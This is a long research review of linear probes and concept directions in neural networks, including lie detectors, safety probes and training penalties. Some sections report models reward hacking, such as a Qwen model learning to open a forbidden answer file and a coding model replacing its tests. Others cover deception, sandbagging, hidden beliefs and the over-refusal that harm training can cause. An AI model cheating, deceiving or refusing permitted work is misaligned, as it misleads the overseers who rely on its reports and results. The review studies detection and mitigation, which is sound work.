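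Amnesic Probing also checks whether the removal took only the intended property. If it did, giving the model the correct value back, with some retraining, should restore its accuracy. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations between words. That removal had deleted 738 directions, nearly all that BERT has, and other information with them.

A finding that a model does not use a property also holds only for the setting tested. In these experiments, BERT was given the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 0.3. A layer before the one tested may also have already used the property.

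One can also test a probe by exchanging a concept's value instead of deleting it. Kumar and colleagues took the part of the activation that the probe reads from a second problem, inserted it into the first, and checked whether the model moved towards the second problem's answer. For quantities used in standard written arithmetic, such as digits and carries, the model's score for that answer rose by 1.70 more than with random directions. This is better evidence than a loss of accuracy after deletion, since damage alone rarely pushes a model towards one particular wrong answer. However, an inserted value can also act through a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs, and the comparison with random directions doesn't rule that out. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* treats detecting, steering and silencing a behaviour as separate tasks that one direction may not perform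 equally well.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

The best-known failure on new inputs involves probes for truth. Researchers had trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and these probes did well on topics they had not seen. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

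| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The training data for the last column included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, and the probes still did little better than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right on a negated statement exactly when it was wrong on the original, so its accuracy would be about 18%. The observed figures lie between that and chance, so ignoring "not" explains at most part of the failure. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

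Newer probes handle negation much better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the general conclusion and proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. It tested this on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the 2025 paper found strong transfer across simple logical changes such as negation, and weaker transfer to question-answering data.

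Poulis and colleagues found that what a probe reads also depends on the layer it is trained on. They trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on such statements. On negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that read whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

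An ordinary test set would not have distinguished the probe at layer 5 from a good one. But the older failure can't be due to using early layers, because Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layers of their model. Their model was also older, they read a different token, and their probes were neural networks with three hidden layers. Any of these differences may have contributed.

Negation was a fairly easy case. Poulis and colleagues also tried statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. The truth direction also changed with the prompt. When the prompt asked whether a simple statement was correct, the direction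 was nearly perpendicular to the one found without that question. The four models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

### From truth to lying

A requirement about deception needs more than a truth probe. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably mislead with statements that aren't false. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag those statements.

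A false statement may also not be a lie, because the model may be playing a character who believes it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models that had adopted personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested whether eight published probes flag the falsehoods or follow the persona's beliefs. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona, because a probe then can't do well by recognising the prompt.

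It is also hard to know whether a model believes the opposite of what it writes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which one could confirm in their chains of thought. Both probes did much worse on these models. A second language model that read the chain of thought still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. This comparison favours the second model, since the study could only include beliefs that appear in the chain of thought. The probes' decline is still a problem, because their main purpose is to catch models that lie without being told to.

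### How well safety probes transfer

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (October 2026) used the same procedure for three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each behaviour, they trained five probes, which differed in how they found the direction and how they combined the readings from a text's tokens. The table gives the best AUROC among the five probes for each behaviour.

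| Behaviour | Held-out data of the training kind | New data | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | AI Liar | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Roleplaying | 0.706 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.996 | Real conversations with an assistant | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | Arithmetic | 0.879 |

The two deception results differ because the datasets pair their examples differently. In the training pairs, the assistant begins to state the same true fact twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to be deceptive. AI Liar also pairs identical answers with different instructions. Roleplaying instead pairs an honest answer with a lie in the same situation. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise a deceptive role, which helps little in Roleplaying, where the model has the same role in both cases.

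The sycophancy score needs a similar check. In the training data, every sycophantic reply agrees with the user, but so do 29% of the candid ones, because the user was right. A probe that read only agreement would rank a pair correctly in the other 71% of cases and tie in the rest, which would give an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The 0.976 is well above this, but the 0.879 on arithmetic is barely above it, if that data has a similar mix of candid replies. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't test their probes for this shortcut.

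Other groups have reported scores of about 0.96 on Roleplaying and on the real conversations, using models with 70 billion parameters. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason these scores are about 0.2 higher. But they also cite a direct comparison in which the same kind of high-stakes probe scored 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 on one with 70 billion, a difference of only about 0.03.

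Part of the loss comes from the choice of direction. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on Roleplaying, again with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested it on a model's reports about its own insider trading. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 when the probe could use only directions selected for what they appeared to encode. For sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, the same restriction raised the AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.662, although a search found directions that would have given 0.832. The activations contained a usable signal, but the training data didn't lead the probe to it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) traced the poor transfer of probes for harmful requests to the trigger words and instruction form that the probes had learned.

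### Probes from a handful of examples

A developer who wants to detect rare misbehaviour may have only a few real cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples to recognise spam with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For the honesty task, they kept only questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to lie. This choice of data addresses ownership, because a wrong answer can no longer be explained by simple ignorance.

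Normal examples (negatives) are plentiful, so Tyagi and Heimersheim compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on a few positives and many negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. With few positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. The advantage almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives. Doubling the positives with spam written by GPT-4o mini helped about as much as doubling them with real examples. Using ten or twenty times as many generated messages made the probes worse, probably because they began to respond to the messages' style.

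The title overstates these results. When the spam probes moved from emails to text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012. At a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, probes trained with the extra negatives caught 3 percentage points less spam than probes trained on balanced data. Tyagi and Heimersheim also warn that spam is an easy concept for current models. A few examples can be enough to decode a concept, but the positives among them will happen to share many other properties. More negatives help rule out those properties only if some of the negatives have them too.

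### The same probe on different hardware and software

Even with the same model and input, activations vary slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. That order can change with the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) asked whether this matters for probes. Khatri trained 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B to classify film reviews and spam, then varied the batch size and the number format.

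The effect is negligible for probes that read the end of the prompt. Accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons, and 0.08% of individual verdicts changed. For probes that read the twentieth token of the model's answer, 2.8% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.3 points on average because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other.

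The verdicts changed mostly because the text did. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues differently. When the two runs produced the same tokens, 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% when the tokens differed. A monitor of the model's output can therefore raise an alarm in one run but not in the next because the model wrote something else. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these, because safety probes work at low false-alarm rates on harder cases.

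In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), an earlier paper Khatri co-wrote, probes on Llama-3.1-8B detected harmful content in three data sets. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that were correct, were 99%, 83% and 84%. *Do All LLMs Know When They're Being Harmful?*, by Khatri and Chan (August 2026), reproduced safety probes of this kind across several model families. According to Khatri, they also found that batch size has little effect on prompt activations, which agrees with the later, larger measurement.

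A finished probe can stop working after a software update, even when a retrained one would work. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) re-ran published probes for seven models with current software and counted how many of 40 attacks each one halted. For five models, the result was within 2 percentage points of the published figure. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 82% to 92%, and for Mistral-7B, it fell from 82% to 12%. New probes trained on the original 90 examples halted 82% of attacks for Llama and 80% for Mistral, so Mistral's activations still contained the information. But at the layer that the published Mistral probe used, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.21 with the old one. Khatri found that rounding had a small effect, but kept the software fixed, so that result does not show that a probe will still work after an upgrade. A developer who updates the software should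 check the probe again on labelled examples.

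## Where do spurious concept directions come from, and what do they do to a requirement?

A spurious direction is a concept direction that tracks something correlated with the concept in the probe's training examples. It can arise because the examples differ in more than the concept, because the model links two concepts, or because the training method selects whatever detects the concept best. This last cause applies even when the examples are perfect, and it does the most harm to reliance requirements.

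### Examples that differ in more than the concept

The difference of means includes every way in which two sets of examples differ on average. For language models, the examples are prompts. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as things besides the concept that often differ between the two sets, and any of these can end up in the direction.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case that is certain to produce a spurious direction. The models had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On contradictory pairs, success almost always means answering "contradiction" and failure means answering "entailment". Subtracting the average representation for failures from the average for successes therefore mostly gives a preference for one answer over the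 other, rather than a direction for sound reasoning. A direction found by principal component analysis had the same fault, and steering the model with it lowered accuracy on entailment pairs to 44.2%.

A concept direction depends as much on the counterexamples as on the examples. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin lesions and built directions for signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random images as counterexamples, the probes for these signs were right only 50% to 65% of the time. With images that experts had marked as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60% to 75%. But the direction for "regular vascular structures" was then more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites.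 Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two concepts shared counterexamples. Subtracting "no vascular structures" from either concept leaves a direction that partly represents "has vascular structures". They concluded that neither set of directions could support claims about what the network uses.

Sorting unrelated images by how strongly they score on a concept direction is an easy way to find such extra associations. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, and the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" direction, the top three all showed women.

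### Testing a direction against chance

Any two sets of images, even random ones, give a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore published a significance test with their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). For the class "zebra" and the concept "stripes", the TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which a small step along the concept direction raises the network's score for "zebra". A score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence on the class. Kim and colleagues retrain the direction against fresh random counterexamples, typically 500 times, and accept the concept only if a t-test finds that the TCAV scores differ from 0.5.

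*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) found that this t-test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts studied, because it underestimates how much the scores of meaningless directions vary. The paper's replacement shuffles the labels of the concept's examples many times, trains a direction on each shuffled set, and checks whether the real direction stands out from those directions. Its false positive rate on the same concepts was 0%.

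*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) identifies another fault, which comes from counting only the sign of the slope. Suppose the head is linear and doesn't depend on the concept. The estimated direction is always slightly off, so the slope along it is slightly above or below zero. For a linear head the slope is the same for every image, so the score is either 1 or 0. More examples shrink the error, but it is still as likely to be positive as negative. The paper replaces the count with a smooth function that gives about one half when the slope is near zero. One version gives a calibrated probability that the concept raises the class score.

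Even a perfect test of this kind only rules out chance. Like the control with random labels, it can't detect when a direction tracks a real but unintended property.

### Concepts that the model ties together

Nicolson and colleagues studied correlated concepts by generating images of coloured and textured shapes and training one network on each of three versions of the data. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The cosine between the directions for "red" and "triangle" rose from one version to the next, and in the third it was almost as high as the cosine between two directions for the same concept.

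They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the second, "red" did too. That network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in its test set, where triangles could also have other colours, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. If a requirement that the classifier ignore colour were written with this "red" direction, the network would appear to violate it, although it probably doesn't.

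Better examples may not solve this. Separating red from triangle would require red squares, but the second network never saw any in training, and nobody knows in advance how it represents them. Even in well-mixed data, the directions for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosines, so the direction for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

A direction also belongs to a particular layer. Nicolson and colleagues prove that steps along two directions in different layers can have the same effect on every input only under conditions that a real network is unlikely to meet. Scores from different layers can contradict each other. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" appeared to raise the class score at one layer and lower it at the next, although shape probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer. Across all concepts and classes in the artificial data,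 at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in 23% of cases, compared with 14% for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. A reliance requirement that passes at one layer may therefore fail at another.

### Probes that take more than they need

A probe can use a correlated property even when this doesn't make it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression ends up at the same boundary if the classes are separable and training runs long enough.

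Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the sign of the first gives a person's gender and the sign of the second gives their profession. The training examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1) for one gender and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) for the other. A probe along (1, 0) classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. A probe along (1, 1) also classifies all four correctly, but with a margin of 1.41, so training to maximize the margin selects it. This probe tilts toward profession even though each gender has one example of each profession, because the two numbers have the same sign in the two examples nearest the first probe's boundary. The difference between the mean activations for the two genders is (4, 0), which points exactly along gender.

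The tilt can do damage when someone uses the probe to remove gender. Suppose that a fair classifier reads only the second number, and take two people with the same profession:

| Person | Activation | After deleting (1, 0) | After deleting (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Second | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) |

Deleting the tilted direction makes the classifier output −1 for one person and 2 for the other, so a classifier that was fair before the correction now discriminates by gender. Repeating the deletion with new probes, as Amnesic Probing does, can't undo the mixing and may eventually erase everything. Kumar, Tan and Sharma therefore argue that a drop in accuracy after such a removal is poor evidence that the model was using the concept. In their experiments, applying the removal to text classifiers that didn't use the concept made them either start using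 it or become less accurate.

### Why the best detector points away from the concept

With only four examples, the tilt could be an accident of the sample. But a detector can point away from the concept even with unlimited data. Suppose that a concept moves activations along (1, 0), and that activations also vary for unrelated reasons. Some of this noise is shared and moves both entries together, along (1, 1), and a little more affects each entry separately. Within each class, the covariance is

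Σ = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]].

The best linear detector points along Σ⁻¹(1, 0), which is proportional to (1.1, −1). The second entry doesn't depend on the concept but contains the shared noise, so subtracting it from the first entry cancels most of that noise. If the concept shifts the first entry by 1 and the noise is normally distributed, this raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.95. Although this detects the concept better, the detector's direction is about 42 degrees away from the concept's. The difference of means averages out the noise and recovers the concept's direction, (1, 0).

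Fel and colleagues trace this distinction to neuroimaging, where researchers separate the pattern in which a signal appears from the filter that best extracts it. For a requirement, it is useful to distinguish a detecting direction, which is best for telling whether the concept is present, from a changing direction, along which activations move when the concept changes.

A reliance requirement needs the changing direction. The table compares three linear heads and measures each violation as the squared slope along a unit direction. For this direction, the intended requirement uses (1, 0) and the written one uses the detector.

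| Weights of the head | Intended violation | Written violation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.55 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.45 |

The first head meets the written requirement exactly, since 1 × 1.1 − 1.1 × 1 = 0, but its output still changes by the full amount when the concept changes. The third head ignores the concept, yet the written requirement penalises it. Training against the detector would therefore push a head towards the first and away from the third. A valid proof that the first head meets the written requirement would not show whether its output depends on the concept.

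Deleting the detector's direction from the activations doesn't help either, because the concept still shifts the edited activations by about (0.45, 0.50), which a new probe can detect.

For monitoring, and for a probe in the precondition of a proof, the detector is the better choice because it corrects for noise. A project that both monitors a concept and limits reliance on it may therefore need two directions. The detector's advantage assumes that the noise stays the same. If the two entries stop varying together on new inputs, subtracting one from the other adds noise instead of removing it.

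### Evidence from trained networks

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured this divergence in image classifiers. They added concepts to images artificially, for example by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. The true direction for each image is the altered image's activation minus the original's. In all 13 convolutional layers of the classifier VGG16, and on three data sets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the direction found by a support vector machine, a common margin-maximising probe. The support vector machine was better at detecting the concept.

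They also tested a training penalty on the squared slope along each direction. They had printed the timestamp on 1% of the melanoma photographs and on no others, so that networks would learn it as a shortcut. In VGG16, 62% of the evidence for the decision came from the timestamp, as measured by an attribution method. The penalty reduced this to 55% with the support vector machine's direction and to 26% with the difference of means.

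Results were mixed in another network, ResNet18. When every test image had a timestamp, the support vector machine raised accuracy from 54% to 59%, and the difference of means raised it to 73%. But on clean images, the difference of means lowered accuracy from 84% to 76%, while the support vector machine lowered it only to 82%. On X-rays of children's hands, where the shortcut was extra brightness, a logistic probe reached 74% accuracy, compared with 67% for the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction.

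In 2026, Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison on DINOv2, a more recent vision model, using their own version of Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with separate backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training data every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a classifier can succeed by using the background. The team froze DINOv2 and trained only the head, penalizing it for relying on the background. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, was about 90% when the background direction was found with the difference of means and about 80% when it was found with a logistic probe. Both directions came from the same balanced examples, so the gap comes from the method of finding the direction.

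They then tried a family of directions that includes both extremes. For a direction v, let R² be the squared correlation between the reading z·v and the concept, and let V be the variance of that reading. Each member of the family maximises

R² × V^γ

for some γ of at least 0. With γ = 0, only detection counts, and the result is the best linear detector. With very large γ, only variance counts. The difference of means is the case γ = 1. To see why, write Δ for the difference between the two averages. For a concept that is present in half the examples, R² × V = (v·Δ)²/4, and among vectors of length 1 this is largest when v points along Δ.

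The pure detector did worst, with a worst-group accuracy of about 61% for a linear head and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased and levelled off between 1 and 2, though the nonlinear head did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5 than at γ = 1. The difference of means is therefore one of several good choices and not always the best. Fel and colleagues suggest that a detector gives more weight to directions along which activations hardly vary, so penalising those directions still lets the head use the background where it varies a lot.

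In language models, the theory's predictions hold for some concepts but not others. Bajwa and Poesio tested each direction as a detector and for steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected better and the difference of means steered better, as the theory predicts. For sycophancy, both results were reversed. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this partly to the data, so the choice of method can't be separated from the choice of examples. Steering, like inserting a value from another problem, is only indirect evidence of what a model relies on.

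### Remedies and what they leave open

How accurately the difference of means captures a concept depends on how well its examples are balanced for other properties. Suppose that, in the two-dimensional example, a second property moves activations along (0, 1) as far as the concept moves them along (1, 0).

| Examples with the concept that also have the second property | Examples without the concept that have it | Difference of means | Angle from the concept |
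|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | (1, 0) | 0° |
| 60% | 40% | (1, 0.2) | 11° |
| 90% | 10% | (1, 0.8) | 39° |

In the last row, the difference of means is almost as far off as the detector, and collecting more examples of the same kind won't correct it. Balancing the second property solves the problem, but someone has to think of that property and label it. For the contradiction task, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* proposes balancing successes and failures by answer, swapping the answer labels in the prompts, or removing the part of the direction that acts directly on the output tokens. All three require the researcher to have already found the confounder.

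Paired examples require less foresight, because subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever they share, including properties that nobody has named. Fel and colleagues estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both land and water. It is harder to edit a motorway photograph so that only the bend in the road changes, or to rewrite a harmful request so that only its harmfulness changes. Subtraction also keeps everything that differs within a pair, such as the assistant's assigned role in Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs.

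Another precaution is to estimate the direction several times and check whether the results agree. Nicolson and colleagues recommend doing this at several layers, and checking whether the directions for related concepts relate as expected. Agreement between runs on the same kind of data shows only that chance has little effect on the result. If nine in ten examples share a confounder, every run's direction will reflect it. Comparing directions from data sets that different people built in different ways is more informative, because these are less likely to share a confounder. If all the examples come from one source, Schnoor and colleagues' analysis favours estimating a single direction from all of them over splitting them to estimate several directions and averaging the scores.

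A requirement can also cover several directions, so the head must ignore a whole subspace. Fel and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, where a classifier for collapsed lungs can detect the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition instead of the collapse itself. Drains differ in side, position and angle, so one direction may not capture them all. A language model first picked out features that seemed to mark tubes. Fel and colleagues then ranked 600 X-rays by these features, separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, and formed 240 pairs, each with one high-ranking and one low-ranking image. The average difference within pairs gave the first direction, and the main ways those differences varied gave seven more. The eight directions worked better than the first alone. The ranking needed no drain labels, although they had used such labels to balance the 600 images.

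Every added direction also removes information available to the head, possibly including evidence of the collapsed lung itself. In the two-dimensional example, the detector and the difference of means together span the whole plane, so a linear head that ignores both must give every input the same output.

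## Does training a model to meet a concept requirement change its behaviour?

Training with a concept requirement can reduce unwanted behaviour, in some experiments almost to zero. A model might learn to satisfy the probe without changing its behaviour, so the evidence has to come from something other than the probe. Researchers have used labelled test images, records of which files a model opened, and second models that grade its answers. Most of the language models tested are small, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and the largest has 32 billion.

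### Classifiers that rely on a shortcut

As well as training only a head to tell landbirds from waterbirds, Fel and colleagues trained all of DINOv2, including the encoder, on the same task. The background again matched the class for all 2,066 training birds, and they tested the model on 256 new birds, each shown on both backgrounds.

After ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. A network that used only the background would misclassify every bird on the unusual background and score 0%, so this one had learned something about birds. Adding a penalty at the last layer for relying on the background raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how the penalty measured reliance. Applying the penalty at a middle layer gave between 85.9% and 93.8%. These figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The comparison is slightly uneven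 because the penalty uses pictures of 64 birds, each on both backgrounds, and ordinary training doesn't. With a frozen encoder, deleting the background direction from the activations worked about as well as the penalties.

Hiding part of an image shows more directly what a classifier uses. For photographs of chain saws, Fel and colleagues trained one head to rely on the saw and another to rely on the wood. Hiding the saw lowered the first head's score for "chain saw" by about 63%. It barely changed the second head's score, which fell by about 75% when they hid the wood. A requirement can therefore determine which of two cues a network uses, even when that cue is a poor one.

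The chest X-rays pose the same problem as the birds, but with real images. In the 1,152 training X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain and no other patient does. A head trained on them reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a head trained on balanced data. A penalty along a direction computed from drain labels closed most of this gap. When a language model picked the suspicious features instead, several penalties matched or exceeded the accuracy from balanced data.

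The language model did about as well when its instructions didn't mention drains as when they did. Asked only for cues that are not themselves evidence of a collapsed lung, it also picked out electrode leads, printed text and image borders. This is encouraging, since people often don't know which shortcut a network has learned. But each group has only 25 patients, so a single patient changes a run's result by 4 percentage points. Even the balanced head's 56% is close to what guessing would give, so removing the shortcut did not produce a good detector of collapsed lungs.

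### Sycophancy that no single example shows

A model can also pick up unwanted behaviour from training data in which hardly any example shows it. OLMo 3, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one in each pair. To measure sycophancy, Fel and colleagues ask a factual multiple-choice question, tell the model that its answer is wrong, and count how often it changes the answer.

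A language model used to check the training data flagged sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples, and more often in rejected answers than in chosen ones. The likely cause is the contrast within each pair of answers. A large model wrote most of the chosen answers and a small model the rejected ones, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one. Training a model to prefer the large model's answers may also teach it the large model's other habits, including ones not visible in those answers.

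This makes the data hard to clean. Removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a sycophancy probe reduced sycophancy only slightly. Changing the reward for individual answers and adding prompts during training that account for the unwanted behaviour each worked no better than lowering the learning rate. A lower learning rate reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything.

A reliance penalty on the sycophancy direction worked much better. In models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, Fel and colleagues found that sycophancy then stayed close to its level before DPO, while the average score on six benchmarks rose about as much as with ordinary DPO. In the 7-billion-parameter model, most of the effect came from a few layers. Copying just five consecutive layers from the penalised model into the ordinary DPO model achieved up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy.

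However, only the penalty that multiplies the slope by the concept coordinate worked. Adding noise along the direction and swapping in another example's coordinate both failed here, although all three penalties had worked on the birds, so a penalty's success on one task doesn't show that it will work on another. A low rate of changed answers is also not always good, because a model that never changed its answer would score zero for sycophancy but would keep its wrong answers when the user was right.

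### A forbidden file

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, including cheating. Fel and colleagues studied this using the model Qwen3.5-9B and a number puzzle called Countdown. The model reads numbers from a file and must combine them into an expression that equals a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A second file contains the target itself, but the prompt forbids the model from opening it.

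At the start, the model opened the forbidden file in about 15% of attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. Subtracting the score for a random direction from the reward made no difference. Subtracting a score for cheating nearly eliminated the behaviour within about ten updates, and honest solutions rose to between 96% and 98% of puzzles. Results are averages over three seeds.

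Fel and colleagues then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file that contained the answer. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Training on Countdown | Opened the forbidden chess file | Solved the chess puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48% to 60% |
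| Penalty from a separate frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

The change therefore carried over to a new but closely related task. In Countdown, the target is always the lowest number in the range, so a model that learns this can earn the full reward without opening the file. Penalties may work less well on tasks where honest success is harder. The experiment shows that a concept score can control this behaviour, but not that one is necessary, because the three baselines did not include a direct penalty for opening the file, which a simple log would record.

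The third baseline, which left every attempt that opened the file out of training, prevented cheating in only one of three runs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found something similar in a coding task where a model can pass by replacing the test program with its own. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the intended task. They used perfect labels to remove every hack from training, but hacking still took over in four of ten runs. The labels did not count replacing the tests as a hack if the model also solved the problem correctly, so replacing the tests continued to earn rewards. Leaving out bad examples also gives the model no penalty for producing them.

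### Harmful answers and the cost in refusals

In Countdown, the concept penalty supplemented a reward for solving the puzzle. In the experiment on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues used the concept score as the entire reward, with only a separate term to keep the model close to a reference model. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct altered to remove its tendency to refuse. A frozen copy of each model scored the answers along a harmfulness direction.

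They measured the result with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that scores answers to harmful requests, with lower scores for less harmful answers. They also counted how many safe prompts the model answered, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect harm score. The table gives the results for Mistral on two collections of harmful requests, JailbreakBench and ClearHarm.

| Training | Harm score, JailbreakBench | Harm score, ClearHarm | Safe prompts answered | New safe prompts answered |
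|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.73 | 98% | 91% |
| DPO with StrongREJECT choosing the answers | 0.25 | 0.38 | 92% | 91% |
| Penalty through a probe on the model's own activations | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% |
| Reward from the frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 80% | 67% |

For Llama, training with the reward from the frozen copy lowered the JailbreakBench score from 0.71 to 0.01, and the model still answered 86% of the safe prompts. The two trained models therefore refused 14% to 20% of these prompts. That range understates how often they refuse safe prompts, because Fel and colleagues used the same prompts to select the models. For each method, they chose the version with the lowest JailbreakBench score among those that answered at least 80% of the safe prompts and kept most of their general ability. The selected Mistral model only just met the 80% minimum. On safe prompts not used for selection,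 it failed to answer 33%, compared with 9% before training. For Llama, the figure rose from 11% to 19%.

The extra refusals don't fully explain the lower harm scores. No strength of the probe penalty brought the harm score below 0.15 while meeting the same limits on refusals and general ability. Harm scores also fell just as far on ClearHarm, which played no part in the selection. But each setting had only one seed, and the table shows the best of many settings, so a repeat might give somewhat different numbers.

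### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Training can also use concept scores to reward good behaviour. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used them to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They tried the method, which they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards, on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters.

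One probe marks the factual claims in a long answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must choose, in a separate context, whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes then score the retraction or correction by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The reward includes this score and ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.

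Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, provided the labels for all four probes, using web search to check facts. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the trained probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This total has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
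|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without help | 10 |
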